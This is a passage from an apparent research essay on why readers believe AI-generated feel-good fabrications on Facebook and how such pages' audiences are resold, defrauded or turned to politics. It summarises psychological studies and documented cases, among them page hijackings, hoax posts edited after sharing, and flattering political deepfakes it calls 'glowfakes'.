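Timothy Levine, who studies communication at the University of Oklahoma, offers the broadest explanation. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that they usually don't even consider that it might be false. He thinks this habit is sensible because most people are honest most of the time, and communication would break down if everyone checked everything.

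One reason readers doubt a story is that they can see a motive to lie. When a page accuses a politician of a crime, readers can easily imagine who might have invented the accusation. It is harder to see why anyone would invent a rescue of 47 dogs, especially if the page appears to be run by fans and the adverts are on a different website.

Levine's theory grew out of experiments in which people watched or heard others and judged whether they were lying. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, puts the average score across such studies at just under 54%, when guessing would get 50%. People do better on true statements than on lies because they lean towards belief, so their overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements are true:

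accuracy = (share of true statements × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader correctly accepts 70% of truths and spots 38% of lies. If half of what they hear is true, they will be right 54% of the time. Among friends who are honest nine times out of ten, they will be right 67% of the time, but on a page where nine posts in ten are false, this drops to 41%. They do worse on the page because they judge its posts the same way they judge what their friends say, which is mostly true.

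Participants in these experiments were told to look out for lies. Facebook doesn't give its readers such a prompt, so they are probably even less suspicious. *Documenting the Truth-Default* (Clare, 2019) reports that people seldom assess whether something is true unless someone asks them to.

Truth-default theory fits news less neatly. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people doubt true news more than they believe false news, the opposite of what Levine found for conversation. Perhaps people become suspicious when a researcher shows them a headline and asks whether it is accurate. If so, the theory better explains readers who never ask whether Farage bought a shelter than readers who ask and decide that he did.

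Outside the laboratory, people mostly discover lies later, from evidence or a confession. Both are unlikely for a fabricated good deed, since the page's owner won't confess and the only evidence is usually a lack of news reports. Even a clear correction may not undo the story's effect. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein gave people stories containing statements explicitly marked as false. Participants later misremembered some of these as true, and the false statements affected their judgements whether or not the researchers had distracted them. Someone who sees a comment debunking the dog story could therefore still vaguely remember Farage helping some dogs.

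### Good moods and suspicion

Feel-good stories might also make people less skeptical by cheering them up. The best-known evidence is Forgas and East's *On being happy and gullible* (2008). Participants watched a film chosen to put them in a happy, neutral or sad mood, then saw videos of people denying a theft. Half of the speakers were lying, and they had all been promised free cinema tickets if viewers believed them.

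Forgas's *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust* describes an experiment in which only sad viewers detected lies better than chance. Happy viewers did badly, but so did those in a neutral mood, so the experiment is better evidence that sadness makes people careful than that happiness makes them gullible. A cheerful story may simply fail to put readers on guard.

Forgas thinks a bad mood works as a mild alarm that makes people pay closer attention to details. *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* similarly proposes that sad people attend more to what a speaker says and happy people to how the speaker comes across. What someone says is usually the better guide to whether they are lying.

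In another experiment, Forgas and two colleagues asked people to rate randomly generated sentences such as "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity". People in a good mood found more meaning in the sentences, read them faster and remembered fewer details than people in a neutral or bad mood. But the study seems to have had only about 80 participants, and seeing meaning in nonsense isn't quite the same as believing a news story.

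How easy a claim is to read can also affect whether people believe it. Forgas and Alex Koch showed people 30 obscure claims, some in text that was harder to read because it had less contrast with the background. Participants generally found the clearly printed claims more believable, but those in a sad mood did not. An AI-generated picture and a fluent caption might help a fabrication in much the same way, by making it easy to take in.

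In most of these experiments, the mood came from something unrelated to what people were judging. A Facebook post has to create the mood itself, and a reader who is moved by the story has probably already accepted it to some extent. If Forgas is right, readers of the dog story should also become less careful once Farage has arrived and the dogs are safe.

### Strong feelings of any kind

How strongly readers feel may matter more than whether they feel happy. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 409 Americans how strongly they were feeling each of 20 emotions, then showed them 20 political headlines, half of them false. For nearly every emotion, people who felt it more strongly rated the false headlines as more accurate. Ratings of the true headlines hardly varied with emotion.

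Pleasant and unpleasant feelings had similar effects. In the researchers' model, people with the weakest positive emotions rated the average false headline 1.34 on a scale from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"), while those with the strongest rated it 1.96. For negative emotions, the rating rose from 1.50 to 2.45. The few feelings that showed no clear link with believing false headlines included "interested" and "attentive", which have more to do with concentration.

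Martel and colleagues then ran four experiments with 3,884 people to test whether emotion causes belief. They told some participants to rely on emotion when judging the headlines and others to rely on reason, and three of the experiments included a group with no such instruction. The emotion group rated false headlines at 2.32 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.20 for the group without an instruction, an increase of about 10% measured from the bottom of the scale. Both averages fall between "probably false" and "possibly false", so the instruction mostly made people a little less sure that the headlines were false.

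The instruction was also heavy-handed, as the researchers acknowledge, and some participants may have guessed what they hoped to find. One of the four experiments used a different recruitment service and found essentially no effect, possibly because fewer of its participants followed the instructions. Telling people to use reason didn't help any more than telling them nothing.

A survey in Nigeria further supports the idea that pleasant feelings are a particular problem. In *Happiness and surprise are associated with worse truth discernment of COVID-19 headlines*, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2021) showed 1,341 Facebook users true and false headlines in early April 2020 and asked how each one made them feel. People who felt happy or surprised were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and more willing to share the false ones. People were less likely to believe headlines that made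 them angry or disgusted, whether or not they were true.

Belief could be causing the happiness, rather than the reverse, since a headline announcing a cure for COVID-19 would delight someone who believed it and do little for someone who didn't. Martel and colleagues avoided this problem in their first study by measuring emotions before people saw any headlines, and they found no special role for happiness. Rosenzweig and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other kinds of misinformation, because a new pandemic is an unusually emotional subject.

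The two studies make it plausible that readers scrutinize a moving story less than a dull one, but they don't show that a heart-warming falsehood is easier to believe than a frightening one.

### Why bad news can sound truer

There is also evidence that good news is harder to believe. In *Sad, thus true*, Hilbig (2009) gave people the same facts in positive or negative wording. Some participants read that 80% of German marriages last at least ten years, and others read that 20% of couples divorce within a decade. They rated the truth of each statement on a four-point scale (Pacific Standard, *Sad But True*). In all three experiments, they found the negative version more truthful.

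In *Less Than I Expected and oh so True*, Jaffé and Greifeneder put the effect at 0.60 to 0.82 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium to large. If it applied to Facebook posts, a story about Farage closing a dog shelter should be more convincing than one about Farage saving it.

Jaffé and Greifeneder had trouble repeating the result, though. In the study just mentioned, 182 students judged statements about women in German-speaking countries and believed the positive versions slightly more often. The two psychologists later compared statements about Germany with statements about other countries in *Negative Is True Here and Now, But Not So Much There* (2020). The table gives the share of statements that people judged true in three of these studies, with two groups of participants in the last one.

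| Subject of the statements | Participants | Negative wording | Positive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in German-speaking countries | 182 | 50% | 56% |
| Germany and faraway countries | 58 | 56% | 44% |
| Germany | 67 | 65% | 62% |
| Ireland | 67 | 58% | 62% |

The study of Germany and Ireland is the most careful of the three, because the researchers fixed its design and analysis in advance and used the same 56 statements for both countries. Participants, who all lived in Germany, leaned towards the negative version for Germany and the positive one for Ireland. Jaffé and Greifeneder had predicted this from the theory that people think more about the drawbacks of things close to them and the benefits of things far away. But the differences are only three or four percentage points, and the gap for Germany could easily be chance.

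Distance could help a feel-good fabrication, since most readers will never visit the shelter or meet Peyton Manning. It might also explain why the stories tend to take place away from where the reader lives. But a celebrity someone has followed for twenty years may not feel distant, so it isn't clear whether distance helps the stories on fan pages.

Expectations explain this better. Jaffé and Greifeneder noticed that some of the negative statements people believed were less bad than people had expected. One, for example, was that only 7% of women in German-speaking countries considered their own health bad or very bad. The wording is negative, but the figure is good news to anyone who had guessed a higher one. Some of Hilbig's statements may have worked the same way, including the one about divorce. So people who seemed to prefer bad news may have been accepting news that was better than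 they expected.

Grammar could also contribute. *Negative or Negated, Thus True*, a later set of five studies, separated bad content from words such as "not" and reported that negation was the more stable cause of the effect. A statement that 30% of people are *not* vaccinated might seem truer partly because of its phrasing.

Hilbig's finding therefore doesn't have to conflict with the research on mood and emotion. Forgas changed people's moods before they made judgments, whereas Hilbig changed the wording of a fact. A happy reader could be more trusting overall and still find "20% divorce" more convincing than "80% stay married". The dog story also differs from Hilbig's statistics because its opposite, in which Farage closes the shelter, describes a different event, and people would judge it partly by what they already think of him.

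A finding by Thomas Koch and Christina Peter, which Jaffé and Greifeneder discuss, is closer to the Farage case. Koch and Peter tested political messages and found that positive wording can look like an attempt to persuade, which makes both the message and the politician seem less trustworthy. Many readers would presumably have suspected spin if Reform UK had published the dog story itself, but the same praise looks like somebody else's opinion when it comes from a page called "Britain Awakens".

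Fear seems more common than flattery in the falsehoods that fact-checkers examine. Guo and colleagues used AI to identify the persuasion methods in 214,646 fact-checked claims from 2019 to 2024. About 30% appealed to fear, while 5–7% relied on people's liking for someone. But fact-checkers choose claims partly by how much harm they could do, so these figures may reflect what gets checked more than what people believe.

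### Stories about people readers already like

The dog story probably convinces Farage's supporters more easily than his opponents. Martel and colleagues' experiments give a rough estimate of how much loyalty matters. Among participants given no instruction about emotion or reason, Hillary Clinton's supporters rated false headlines that favoured the Democrats 2.76 out of 6 on average, and those that favoured the Republicans 2.03. Donald Trump's supporters rated false headlines that favoured the Republicans 3.05, and those that favoured the Democrats 2.44.

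People rated a false headline 0.6 to 0.7 points higher when it suited their side. Telling them to rely on emotion added only 0.12. The comparison is rough because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but couldn't assign people's politics. Some of the headlines may also have helped one party by attacking the other. Still, the results suggest that showing a story to people who already like its subject does more for its credibility than making it more touching.

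Psychologists disagree about why loyalty has this effect. Martel and colleagues found that participants who said they relied more on reason than emotion gave lower ratings even to false headlines that suited their own side. If people used their intelligence to defend what they want to believe, as some psychologists think, those who reason more should have been better at talking themselves into believing such headlines. A Farage supporter who believes the dog story probably accepted it without much thought, rather than thinking up reasons to believe it.

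A story can also seem true because it resembles something the reader remembers. Manning's family did adopt a puppy, so a fan who vaguely remembers that might find the shelter story familiar. Repetition can also make a story more believable. Earlier work by Pennycook showed that seeing a false headline makes people more likely to believe it later. That research tested repeated exposure to the same headline, which happens when pages repost a successful item word for word. It is less clear whether reading about Manning's 47 dogs makes the same story about Farage more believable.

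Being wrong about these stories also seems to have no consequences for the reader. Someone who believes in a false cure could get ill, whereas someone who believes that Farage saved some dogs can carry on as before, so it would make sense for readers to check the second claim less carefully. This explanation is mostly common sense, since neither Martel and colleagues nor Rosenzweig and colleagues varied what people stood to lose. A researcher could test it by paying participants for correct answers. If the payments greatly reduced belief in kind stories but not in alarming ones, that would suggest readers had not been trying to judge the kind ones accurately. Low stakes might equally mean that many readers never form a belief at all.

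### How well people spot AI

Readers who recognise a picture as AI-generated have a reason to doubt the caption. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) showed posts made by people or by AI to 785 participants, nearly all from the United States, India and Singapore. Each participant saw 30 posts and said whether they thought a computer had made each one, whether they believed it and whether they would share it.

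The researchers measured people's skill with a statistic called *d′* ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general habit of giving one answer:

*d′* = *z*(share of AI posts called AI) − *z*(share of human posts called AI)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A person who guesses has a *d′* of 0. For someone who favours neither answer, each *d′* corresponds to a percentage of correct answers.

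| Type of post | *d′* | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Social media text without a picture | 0.87 | 67% |
| Average of all types | 1.64 | 79% |
| Social media text with a picture | 2.83 | 92% |

The average of 79% is much better than random guessing, although Shen and colleagues call it only "slightly better". The real percentages were probably somewhat lower, because participants tended to assume that a person had made the post.

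The 92% figure is surprisingly high for the kind of post that content farms publish, and it is probably out of date. Most of the AI material came from Stable Diffusion and older versions of ChatGPT. Participants often spotted it by noticing that the text and picture didn't match, for example in subject or mood. This clue is disappearing because an operator can now ask for a picture that fits the caption. Participants also knew they would answer questions about each post, while most people on Facebook are just scrolling.

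Recognising that AI made a post is also different from recognising that its story is false. Someone might notice that the picture of Farage and the dog looks artificial, take it for an illustration and still believe that he bought the shelter. With news posts, however, participants often concluded that AI had made a post because the story didn't seem true.

The more certain the study's participants were that AI had made a post, the less willing they were to believe or share it. Suspecting AI may well put people off, but the same pattern would appear if disbelief made them suspect AI. To separate the two, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen participants that a post was AI-made and see whether they believed it less.

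People were willing to share some posts even when they thought AI had made them. Shen and colleagues selected 100 posts that participants were about equally sure were AI-made, with ratings around 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Willingness to share averaged 0.65 for the 50 most shareable posts and 0.05 for the 50 least shareable. The more shareable posts had a stronger emotional effect, seemed more trustworthy and had pictures that matched the text better.

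Cheerful posts also scored higher on what the researchers call openness, but this may not mean that people are more accepting of happy AI content. The openness score rises with belief, willingness to share and suspicion that AI made the post. A cheerful post could therefore score higher because people liked it enough to share it, even if they believed it no more than a gloomy one.

The evidence is mixed on the common assumption that older users are the easiest to fool. In the Nigerian survey, older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones. The average age in the survey was only 28, so few participants can have been elderly. Martel and colleagues cite American research that found social media users over 65 visited fake news websites disproportionately often. These findings can both be right, because someone can judge headlines well when asked and still visit unreliable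 websites out of habit or loyalty. Neither finding concerns AI images, so they don't show whether a 70-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to be taken in by the dog picture.

### Praise and politeness

Readers usually see a popular post alongside other people's responses. The dog story comes with thousands of reactions and a column of approving comments, and people tend to treat the behaviour of others as a guide to what is true or acceptable, which psychologists call social proof. Guo and colleagues found appeals to social proof in 20.9% of the claims they studied, but a feel-good post doesn't need to include one because its commenters provide it. An operator can start the approval by using bots to add the first few compliments, and can also delete comments that point out the fake.

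False stories are harder to correct when a friend shares them. Suppose someone shares the story of Lily, who bids her savings for her late mother's police dog, and adds that it made them cry. Replying that Lily doesn't exist would embarrass them in front of their friends and could make the person correcting them look heartless. Most people would probably accept that awkwardness to prevent harm if the post recommended a dangerous cure, but they have less reason to correct a story like Lily's.

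This is an inference from ordinary manners, and some people clearly enjoy correcting others. A tactful friend might also send a correction privately, where nobody else would see it. Either way, the public comments would show less doubt than readers feel.

Sharing a story doesn't prove belief in it either. In the Nigerian survey, 87% of participants wanted to share at least one false headline, and a minority were interested in sharing stories they thought were false. Some may have wanted to warn their friends or have a laugh. People might also share a feel-good story for its sentiment, as they would send a greeting card, or to be seen supporting kindness to animals.

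### Why comments can't show who believes

A comment such as "What a wonderful man" under the Farage story could come from someone who believes he saved the dogs, from a supporter who would praise him under any picture and hasn't considered whether this one is real, or from software an operator uses to make the page look busy. Counting such comments therefore can't show how many people were deceived.

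Reading the comments more closely helps only a little. A detailed reply about the commenter's own rescue dog is more likely to come from a person, but that person may be responding to the subject rather than the claim. A comment that says "This is AI" shows that one reader wasn't fooled, though others may have thought the same and scrolled on. Repeated wording might indicate bots, but many real people also write "God bless him", and AI can now give every fake account its own style.

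The people who comment are also an unusual group. The dog post had about ten reactions for every comment, and an unknown number of people saw it and did nothing. Even if all 4,000 comments had come from sincere believers, they wouldn't show how many of the other viewers were fooled and how many were merely entertained.

Researchers could get a better estimate by placing such a post among real ones in a simulated feed, letting people scroll normally, and only then asking what they remembered and whether they thought the story was true. Asking earlier would prompt the doubts that Levine thinks readers usually lack. Identifying the fake accounts would take evidence that mostly only Meta has, such as login records and the timing of the accounts' activity across many pages.

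## How the audience is used afterwards: resale, fraud and politics

There are documented cases of operators selling pages, cheating followers and feeding them politics. A common theory is that pages full of rescued dogs exist to gather followers for these purposes, but there are very few cases in which anyone watched an operator attract followers with pleasant posts and then use them in one of these ways on the same page. Many operators also have no need to, because the pleasant posts already earn advertising money.

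### The first systematic study

In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) examined 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. They searched for captions that many pages shared, such as "Made it with my own hands", then looked for connected pages. They also took leads from Facebook users who hunt for AI images and, after a few days, from their own feeds. In April 2024 the median page had 81,000 followers.

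The most common subjects were houses and cabins (43 pages), children (28), wood carvings (19) and Jesus (13). Most of these are pleasant, but only some count as feel-good fabrication, since a picture of a log cabin involves no claim that anyone did something kind.

Fifty of the pages had changed their names, and the old names often referred to a completely different subject. One began in 2011 as the page of a touring band, Rock the Nation USA, and had about 9,400 followers. On 29 December 2023 it became "Life Nature" and started posting AI images. It gained 328,900 followers between 31 December and 6 January. A booking agent for the band said hackers had taken the page. Other pages in the sample had once represented a church in Georgia, a windmill seller and a shop in Maryland. 404 Media reported that hackers also took over the page of a California dog rescue, Marley's Mutts, and filled it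 with AI content.

In these cases, the audience came before the pleasant AI pictures, the reverse of the order in the bait theory. A band or a charity had built the audience honestly, and someone else took it over and then posted the pictures. The existing followers may not have been the main reason for the takeover, since the band's 9,400 were a tiny fraction of the page's following a week later. Some of the new followers may have been fake. DiResta and Goldstein saw follower counts on several pages jump after a name change, before the pages had posted anything that could explain it.

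DiResta and Goldstein found fraud on some pages, but not as a later stage. Scam pages posted attractive pictures of animals, homes and designs and implied that they sold what was pictured. Accounts that looked fake, some with stolen and mirrored profile photos, then replied to commenters, offering products that didn't exist or asking for personal details. A sincere compliment on an impossible wood carving probably helps scammers by identifying someone who thinks the carving is real. The researchers saw these approaches but did not see whether anyone paid.

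They didn't interview any operators, and they say the ultimate goal of some pages was unknown. In a radio story carried by WGCU (2024), Goldstein said the pages might later turn to selling goods or to politics, but he thought it more likely that many belonged to people who had simply found a good way to get engagement.

### Audiences for sale

An operator who no longer wants a page can sell it. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, influencers and political consultants. They describe content farms as businesses that build audiences for advertising income or to sell to others as a distribution channel. Awkward old posts can lower the price, but the seller can usually delete them first. One interviewee had hired an operation to post comments for her, then discovered that the same accounts had previously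 posted for the party she opposed.

The best figures on resale come from YouTube, where a channel keeps the same ID when its name changes. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) followed 4,641 channels that owners had advertised on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts, between October 2024 and March 2025. They counted a channel as repurposed if its new name had no visible connection to the old one and its description didn't mention or link to its former identity. By that test, 1,024 of the channels were repurposed, and together they had over 193 million subscribers. The median channel took about a month to change identity after it was listed.

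Just over half of the repurposed channels (545) went on to carry what Cuevas and colleagues call policy-sensitive content, meaning subjects that are open to abuse and that YouTube's rules mostly regulate. Of these, 374 carried ideological content such as news, politics or religion, and 286 carried financial content such as cryptocurrency or gambling, with some overlap. A channel's old subject was a poor predictor of its new one, and even channels listed under "motivation" or "food" could turn to policy-sensitive content. One channel of entertaining facts, made mostly with AI, had 1.19 million subscribers when its owner listed it for sale. It later became a political news channel with no trace of its past. The other 479 channels changed in more innocent ways, such as a sports channel that became a musician's.

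The average repurposed channel gained subscribers over the 12 weeks after a change, and it grew faster than channels that were for sale but hadn't changed. Cuevas and colleagues conclude that most subscribers don't notice. That is plausible, but new subscribers could be masking some departures, and someone who subscribed for the fun facts may never open a video about Ukraine. A subscriber count only measures how many people a buyer might reach, not how many will watch.

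The sales are also partly inferred. Cuevas and colleagues could see that a channel was on the market and later changed, but usually not that anyone had paid for it. The sale prices the site did disclose averaged $731, compared with an average asking price of $5,400. For an operator with steady advertising income, selling at $731 isn't obviously better than keeping the channel.

Fameswap doesn't deal in Facebook pages either, according to their description of it. Facebook, unlike YouTube, also tells followers of popular pages when the name changes. That should make a Facebook audience harder to transfer unnoticed, although it evidently didn't stop whoever renamed the 50 pages in DiResta and Goldstein's sample.

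### Posts that change after people share them

The clearest switch observed on Facebook happens within a single post. Full Fact's *Missing children, lost dogs and escaped snakes* (2023) describes over 1,200 hoax posts in local community groups, covering at least 115 places in Britain. One, from 2 July 2023, was an appeal to people in Doncaster to help find a missing five-year-old called Sofia. The same page posted near-identical appeals in more than 30 other groups. The girl in the picture wasn't missing or called Sofia, and the picture came from a BBC story about two stolen dachshunds.

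About a day later, after more than 100 shares, someone replaced the post's text and picture with an offer for "chocolate lovers" to win hampers worth £500. Facebook allows this, keeps the old likes and shares attached to the new content, and doesn't notify the people who liked or shared the original. A neighbour looking at the post that evening would have seen a chocolate competition that their friends appeared to endorse.

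Full Fact followed the links in a small sample of such posts to a crude website with a real company's branding, and from there to the company itself through a hidden affiliate link, which pays a small commission for each customer sent. Some posts promised a £150 bonus for joining a cashback site whose real bonus was £5. Experts had warned of identity theft and investment scams, but Full Fact found no proven case of anyone losing money, and none of the police forces or fraud investigators it spoke to knew of one. Many of the hoaxes were never changed, and the rest mostly became misleading advertisements.

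The tactic has lasted. Full Fact's *Hoax posts still rife on Facebook 18 months on* covers nine more hoaxes from February 2025, in at least 47 communities. But nearly all of Full Fact's examples rely on alarm or pity, perhaps because hoaxers need people to share a post before someone in the group works out that it is false. People share a missing child alert at once because every hour seems to matter, but they have less reason to hurry with a story about a dog that is already safe.

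### Donations for animals

Appeals for donations are the most direct way to take money from people who love animals. ClickOnDetroit's *Fake Facebook pages impersonate Metro Detroit animal rescue, threatening donations* (2026) describes a page that posed as Happy Paws Haven, a real rescue group. The page had over 23,000 followers and used copied animal pictures and clips to ask for money. The same page gathered the audience and carried out the fraud, but the operator seems to have been impersonating the charity while gathering followers, rather than deciding to defraud them later.

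Fake rescues were already a large business without AI. According to the security company Bitdefender, the Social Media Animal Cruelty Coalition recorded 1,022 links to suspected fake rescues in six weeks of 2024, with 572 million views in total. The videos used stolen clips or staged cruelty. About 21% of the creators asked for donations. The rest apparently wanted only views, which is some evidence that views alone earn enough money even in this business.

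AI has since made the pictures easier to get. In February 2026, posts in a Facebook group claimed that sad-looking dogs at a shelter in San Jose were about to be put down. Phan (2026), in *San Jose Animal Care Center hit hard by fake viral FB post*, reports that the shelter called the photos AI-generated manipulations and that some of the dogs already had new homes. Scammers sometimes also use such posts to ask for money, according to Popular Science's *Scammers use AI-generated images of lost dogs to target pet owners*. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns of fake shelters that collect donations with stolen or AI-generated pictures of pets. None of these sources includes an estimate of how much money the AI versions have brought in.

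All of these appeals need an animal that is still in danger. A happy ending is bad for fundraising, so a fraudster seeking donations would do better to stop the story of the 47 dogs while the shelter still had 72 hours left. Feel-good posts could still help a fraudster by showing which people care about dogs, but no one has documented a page using them this way.

### The Tyra Jackson account

On 22 August 2019, a Twitter account called @IamTyraJackson posted two pictures of the former American football player Warrick Dunn and described his work building houses for single mothers. The tweet got almost 290,000 likes, compared with about 100,000 for a typical tweet from President Trump, who had 67 million followers. Dunn's former coach and the rapper Chuck D both retweeted it.

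Warren and Linvill, who study disinformation at Clemson University, told this story in Rolling Stone that November and called the Dunn tweet a Trojan horse. They believe the people behind the account were successors to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that American prosecutors had indicted over the 2016 election. The account and others they linked to it also posted about racism and sexual assault. One tweet, about police targeting black people in Las Vegas, got over 100,000 likes. Dozens more attacked Joe Biden, who was then running for president.

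The case is good evidence that praise can win an anonymous account a huge audience within a few months of its creation. It is weaker evidence about fabrications, because Dunn's charity work was real. No fact-checker could have debunked the tweet, and no filter for falsehood would have stopped it. If anything, the case suggests that a political operation doesn't need to invent good deeds, because there are plenty of true ones to use.

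Warren and Linvill do describe an equally popular invented story, but it was an insult. Another account they attribute to Russia, @PoliteMelanie, reworked an old urban legend about a poll of 1,000 conservative Christians, 55% of whom said they would disown a child who turned out to be "a homo sapiens". The tweet got nearly 300,000 likes.

The order of events doesn't quite fit the bait theory either, because the Tyra account mixed uplifting and divisive tweets instead of switching from one to the other. Warren and Linvill don't report how many followers the Dunn tweet attracted, or whether those followers paid attention to the attacks on Biden. They infer the Russian connection from the account's behaviour and present it as a belief rather than a proven fact. Their judgement still deserves weight, since they had spent two years studying such accounts and had worked with Twitter to get some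 suspended.

### Pages that turned political

A case from Turkey fits the theory much better because it includes every stage, although the account attracted followers with romantic quotes rather than rescued dogs. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) describes how the account posed as an attractive young woman and tweeted the quotes until it had 40,000 followers. Its owner then sold it on an underground forum. The buyer deleted the old tweets, renamed it "Oy ve Hilesi" ("Vote and Fraud") and used it to attack the organisation Oy ve Ötesi ("Vote and Beyond") during the 2015 elections. In September 2022 it still had 34,000 of its followers.

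Audiences sometimes object to this. Cuevas and colleagues describe an account that more than 22,000 people in Paraguay had followed for news about vaccination sites. In 2022, the followers discovered that it was affiliated with the ruling party, and so many complained that the owners removed it within days.

On Facebook, the best example is still the Groningen couple's page, which drifted from lifestyle posts to politics without being sold and with no sign of a political client. Something similar may be happening in the United States, where content farms have begun making AI images that oppose new data centers. Michael Whitesides of Local Progress, a nonprofit that works with local officials, told 404 Media that this showed how universal the opposition had become. If he is right, the farms are following public opinion, though not always with much success. One such post had only 56 likes and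 five shares.

Other cases look suspicious but prove little. Snopes' *These Pro-DeSantis Facebook Groups Appear Inauthentic. Here’s What We Found* (2022) covers three administrators who ran groups supporting Florida governor Ron DeSantis and a fan group for the television series *Downton Abbey*. One administrator's profile picture was AI-generated. Snopes wondered whether the fan group was there to make the network look authentic. The fan group had 6,600 members and the DeSantis groups had over 94,000, so it can't have supplied much of the political audience. Meta found no violation, and Snopes called its own findings inconclusive.

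Some pages skip the first stage. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, collected 169 posts from ten Facebook pages in the months before the 2024 American election. The posts showed people who were probably AI-generated, many of them military veterans, next to political slogans. One post, in which a veteran said that learning English should be a requirement for citizenship, drew 168,000 likes, comments and shares. Under several of the pictures, commenters thanked the imaginary veterans for their service. The posts had 2.4 million interactions in total. Six of the ten pages had a manager outside the United States.

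These operators could put a sympathetic stranger and a political message in one picture, so they didn't need to build goodwill first. The researchers chose pages because they posted such images and didn't trace what the pages had published in earlier years, so their figures can't show how many wholesome pages later start posting them.

### Flattery as the message

A pleasant post that uses a fake to praise a politician may itself be the political use. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorts political deepfakes by whether they look realistic and whether they flatter their subject. It applies this method to 70 cases from the 2024 American presidential election, drawn from a Purdue University database.

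| | Flattering | Damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Glowfakes, 10.1% | Darkfakes, 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | Fanfakes, 43.5% | Foefakes, 34.8% |

The picture of Farage beside the dog is a glowfake. AI images from Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York, which showed him doing various jobs around the city, were glowfakes too. A fanfake might show Donald Trump as Superman, and a foefake might show his opponent as Darth Vader. Unrealistic fakes made up 78.3% of the sample, so most of these images weren't meant to fool anyone.

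The percentages match 7 glowfakes, 8 darkfakes, 30 fanfakes and 24 foefakes. That makes 69, so one case was presumably left out. These numbers are too small to show whether realistic flattery was rarer than realistic smears. An incident database also includes only the fakes somebody noticed, and a believable picture of a candidate being kind is probably the easiest to miss. Full Fact later found far more than seven such posts on just 11 pages.

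Many writers instead call flattering material "softfakes", but they disagree on what the word covers. Rumman Chowdhury, who coined it, meant images, videos or audio doctored to make a candidate more appealing, which would include the dog story. Daepp and colleagues keep the term for flattering fakes that are obviously artificial, and call realistic ones "auth fakes" because the candidates in their examples had authorised them. Neither term covers a realistic, flattering fake that the politician knew nothing about. The German broadcaster DW has used "softfakes" for any openly artificial campaign image, including frightening ones from the far-right party AfD. "Glowfake" is the more precise word for the pictures on the Farage pages.

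In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit and flagged 5.86% of them as AI-generated. Politically harmful fakes received 0.12% of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were uncommon but drew more views than most other political fakes. These figures don't settle how common flattering fakes are, because the researchers put all realistic fabrications in one category, whether they made a politician look good or bad, and didn't study Facebook.

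### Whether flattering fakes change minds

Political consultants who make this material think it works even when nobody believes it. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian consultant, told Daepp and colleagues that his team made one candidate's picture more cartoonish so that viewers would know it was AI. He said the people who understood the message didn't care whether the image was real. Consultants have an obvious interest in saying so, but some experimental evidence supports the idea.

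*TikTok “edits” can reshape how voters see politicians, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment that Kevin Munger and Valerie Li ran with 2,303 American adults in June 2024. Some participants watched popular TikTok "edits" of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., which set short clips to dramatic music to make a politician look attractive or tough. The rest watched edits of celebrities. Everyone then rated the politicians on a 100-point scale. Trump's rating was 2.2 points higher among people who saw him looking attractive and 3.1 points higher among those who saw him looking tough. Neither of Biden's edits made a significant difference, possibly because they weren't as well made. The changes were fairly similar whichever party the viewers supported.

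These videos made no factual claim, so deception can't explain the result. A fake good deed might be more powerful because it gives people a reason to like the politician as well as a nice picture. But fan pages mostly reach people who already like him, so their opinion of him has less room to improve. Participants also gave their survey ratings after watching the videos, and an effect of two or three points could easily fade within days.

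Wack and Parry (2025), in *Synthetic Diversity*, tested something closer to fabrication. Groups that want independence for South Africa's Western Cape, a cause associated with the white minority, had used AI to create supporters who weren't white. Wack and Parry made similar videos in which an AI-generated black, white or mixed-heritage man read the same advert. They randomly assigned 875 residents of the province to watch one video or none, then asked how warmly they felt about the movement and how many of 100 residents they thought would vote for it.

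Only one of the six main comparisons between the speakers was statistically significant. Black participants who saw the black speaker estimated wider public support than those who saw another speaker. They also felt slightly warmer towards the movement, but that difference could be chance. With six comparisons, the one significant result could be chance too. Wack and Parry labelled half of the videos as made by AI tools, but the label had no detectable effect.

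The South African result, if it holds up, suggests that a fake might change what people think their neighbours believe before it changes their own beliefs. A false story with 40,000 reactions could likewise change what people think their neighbours believe about Farage. But neither experiment used an invented act of kindness, and no published study seems to have measured how one affects a politician's ratings or votes.

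### How often pages change purpose

Researchers have measured the repurposing of accounts on Twitter and YouTube. Elmas and colleagues used an archive of 1% of all tweets from 2011 to 2020, covering 446 million accounts. They trained software to compare an account's name and description before and after a change, and it flagged about 106,000 accounts as possibly repurposed. The researchers describe repurposing as extremely rare. The software made mistakes, and they advise having an expert check each result.

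The YouTube estimate comes from a study with a more careful method. Cuevas and colleagues took a random sample of about 1.4 million channels from Social Blade, a site that tracks 68 million of them, and compared each channel in early 2025 with the same channel about three months later. They used an AI model to identify which of the 10,200 renamed channels had taken on a new identity, and checked a tenth of its answers by hand. They estimated that about 0.25% of all channels had done so, which comes to more than 160,000 of the channels Social Blade tracks. If that rate held all year, roughly one channel in a hundred would change purpose.

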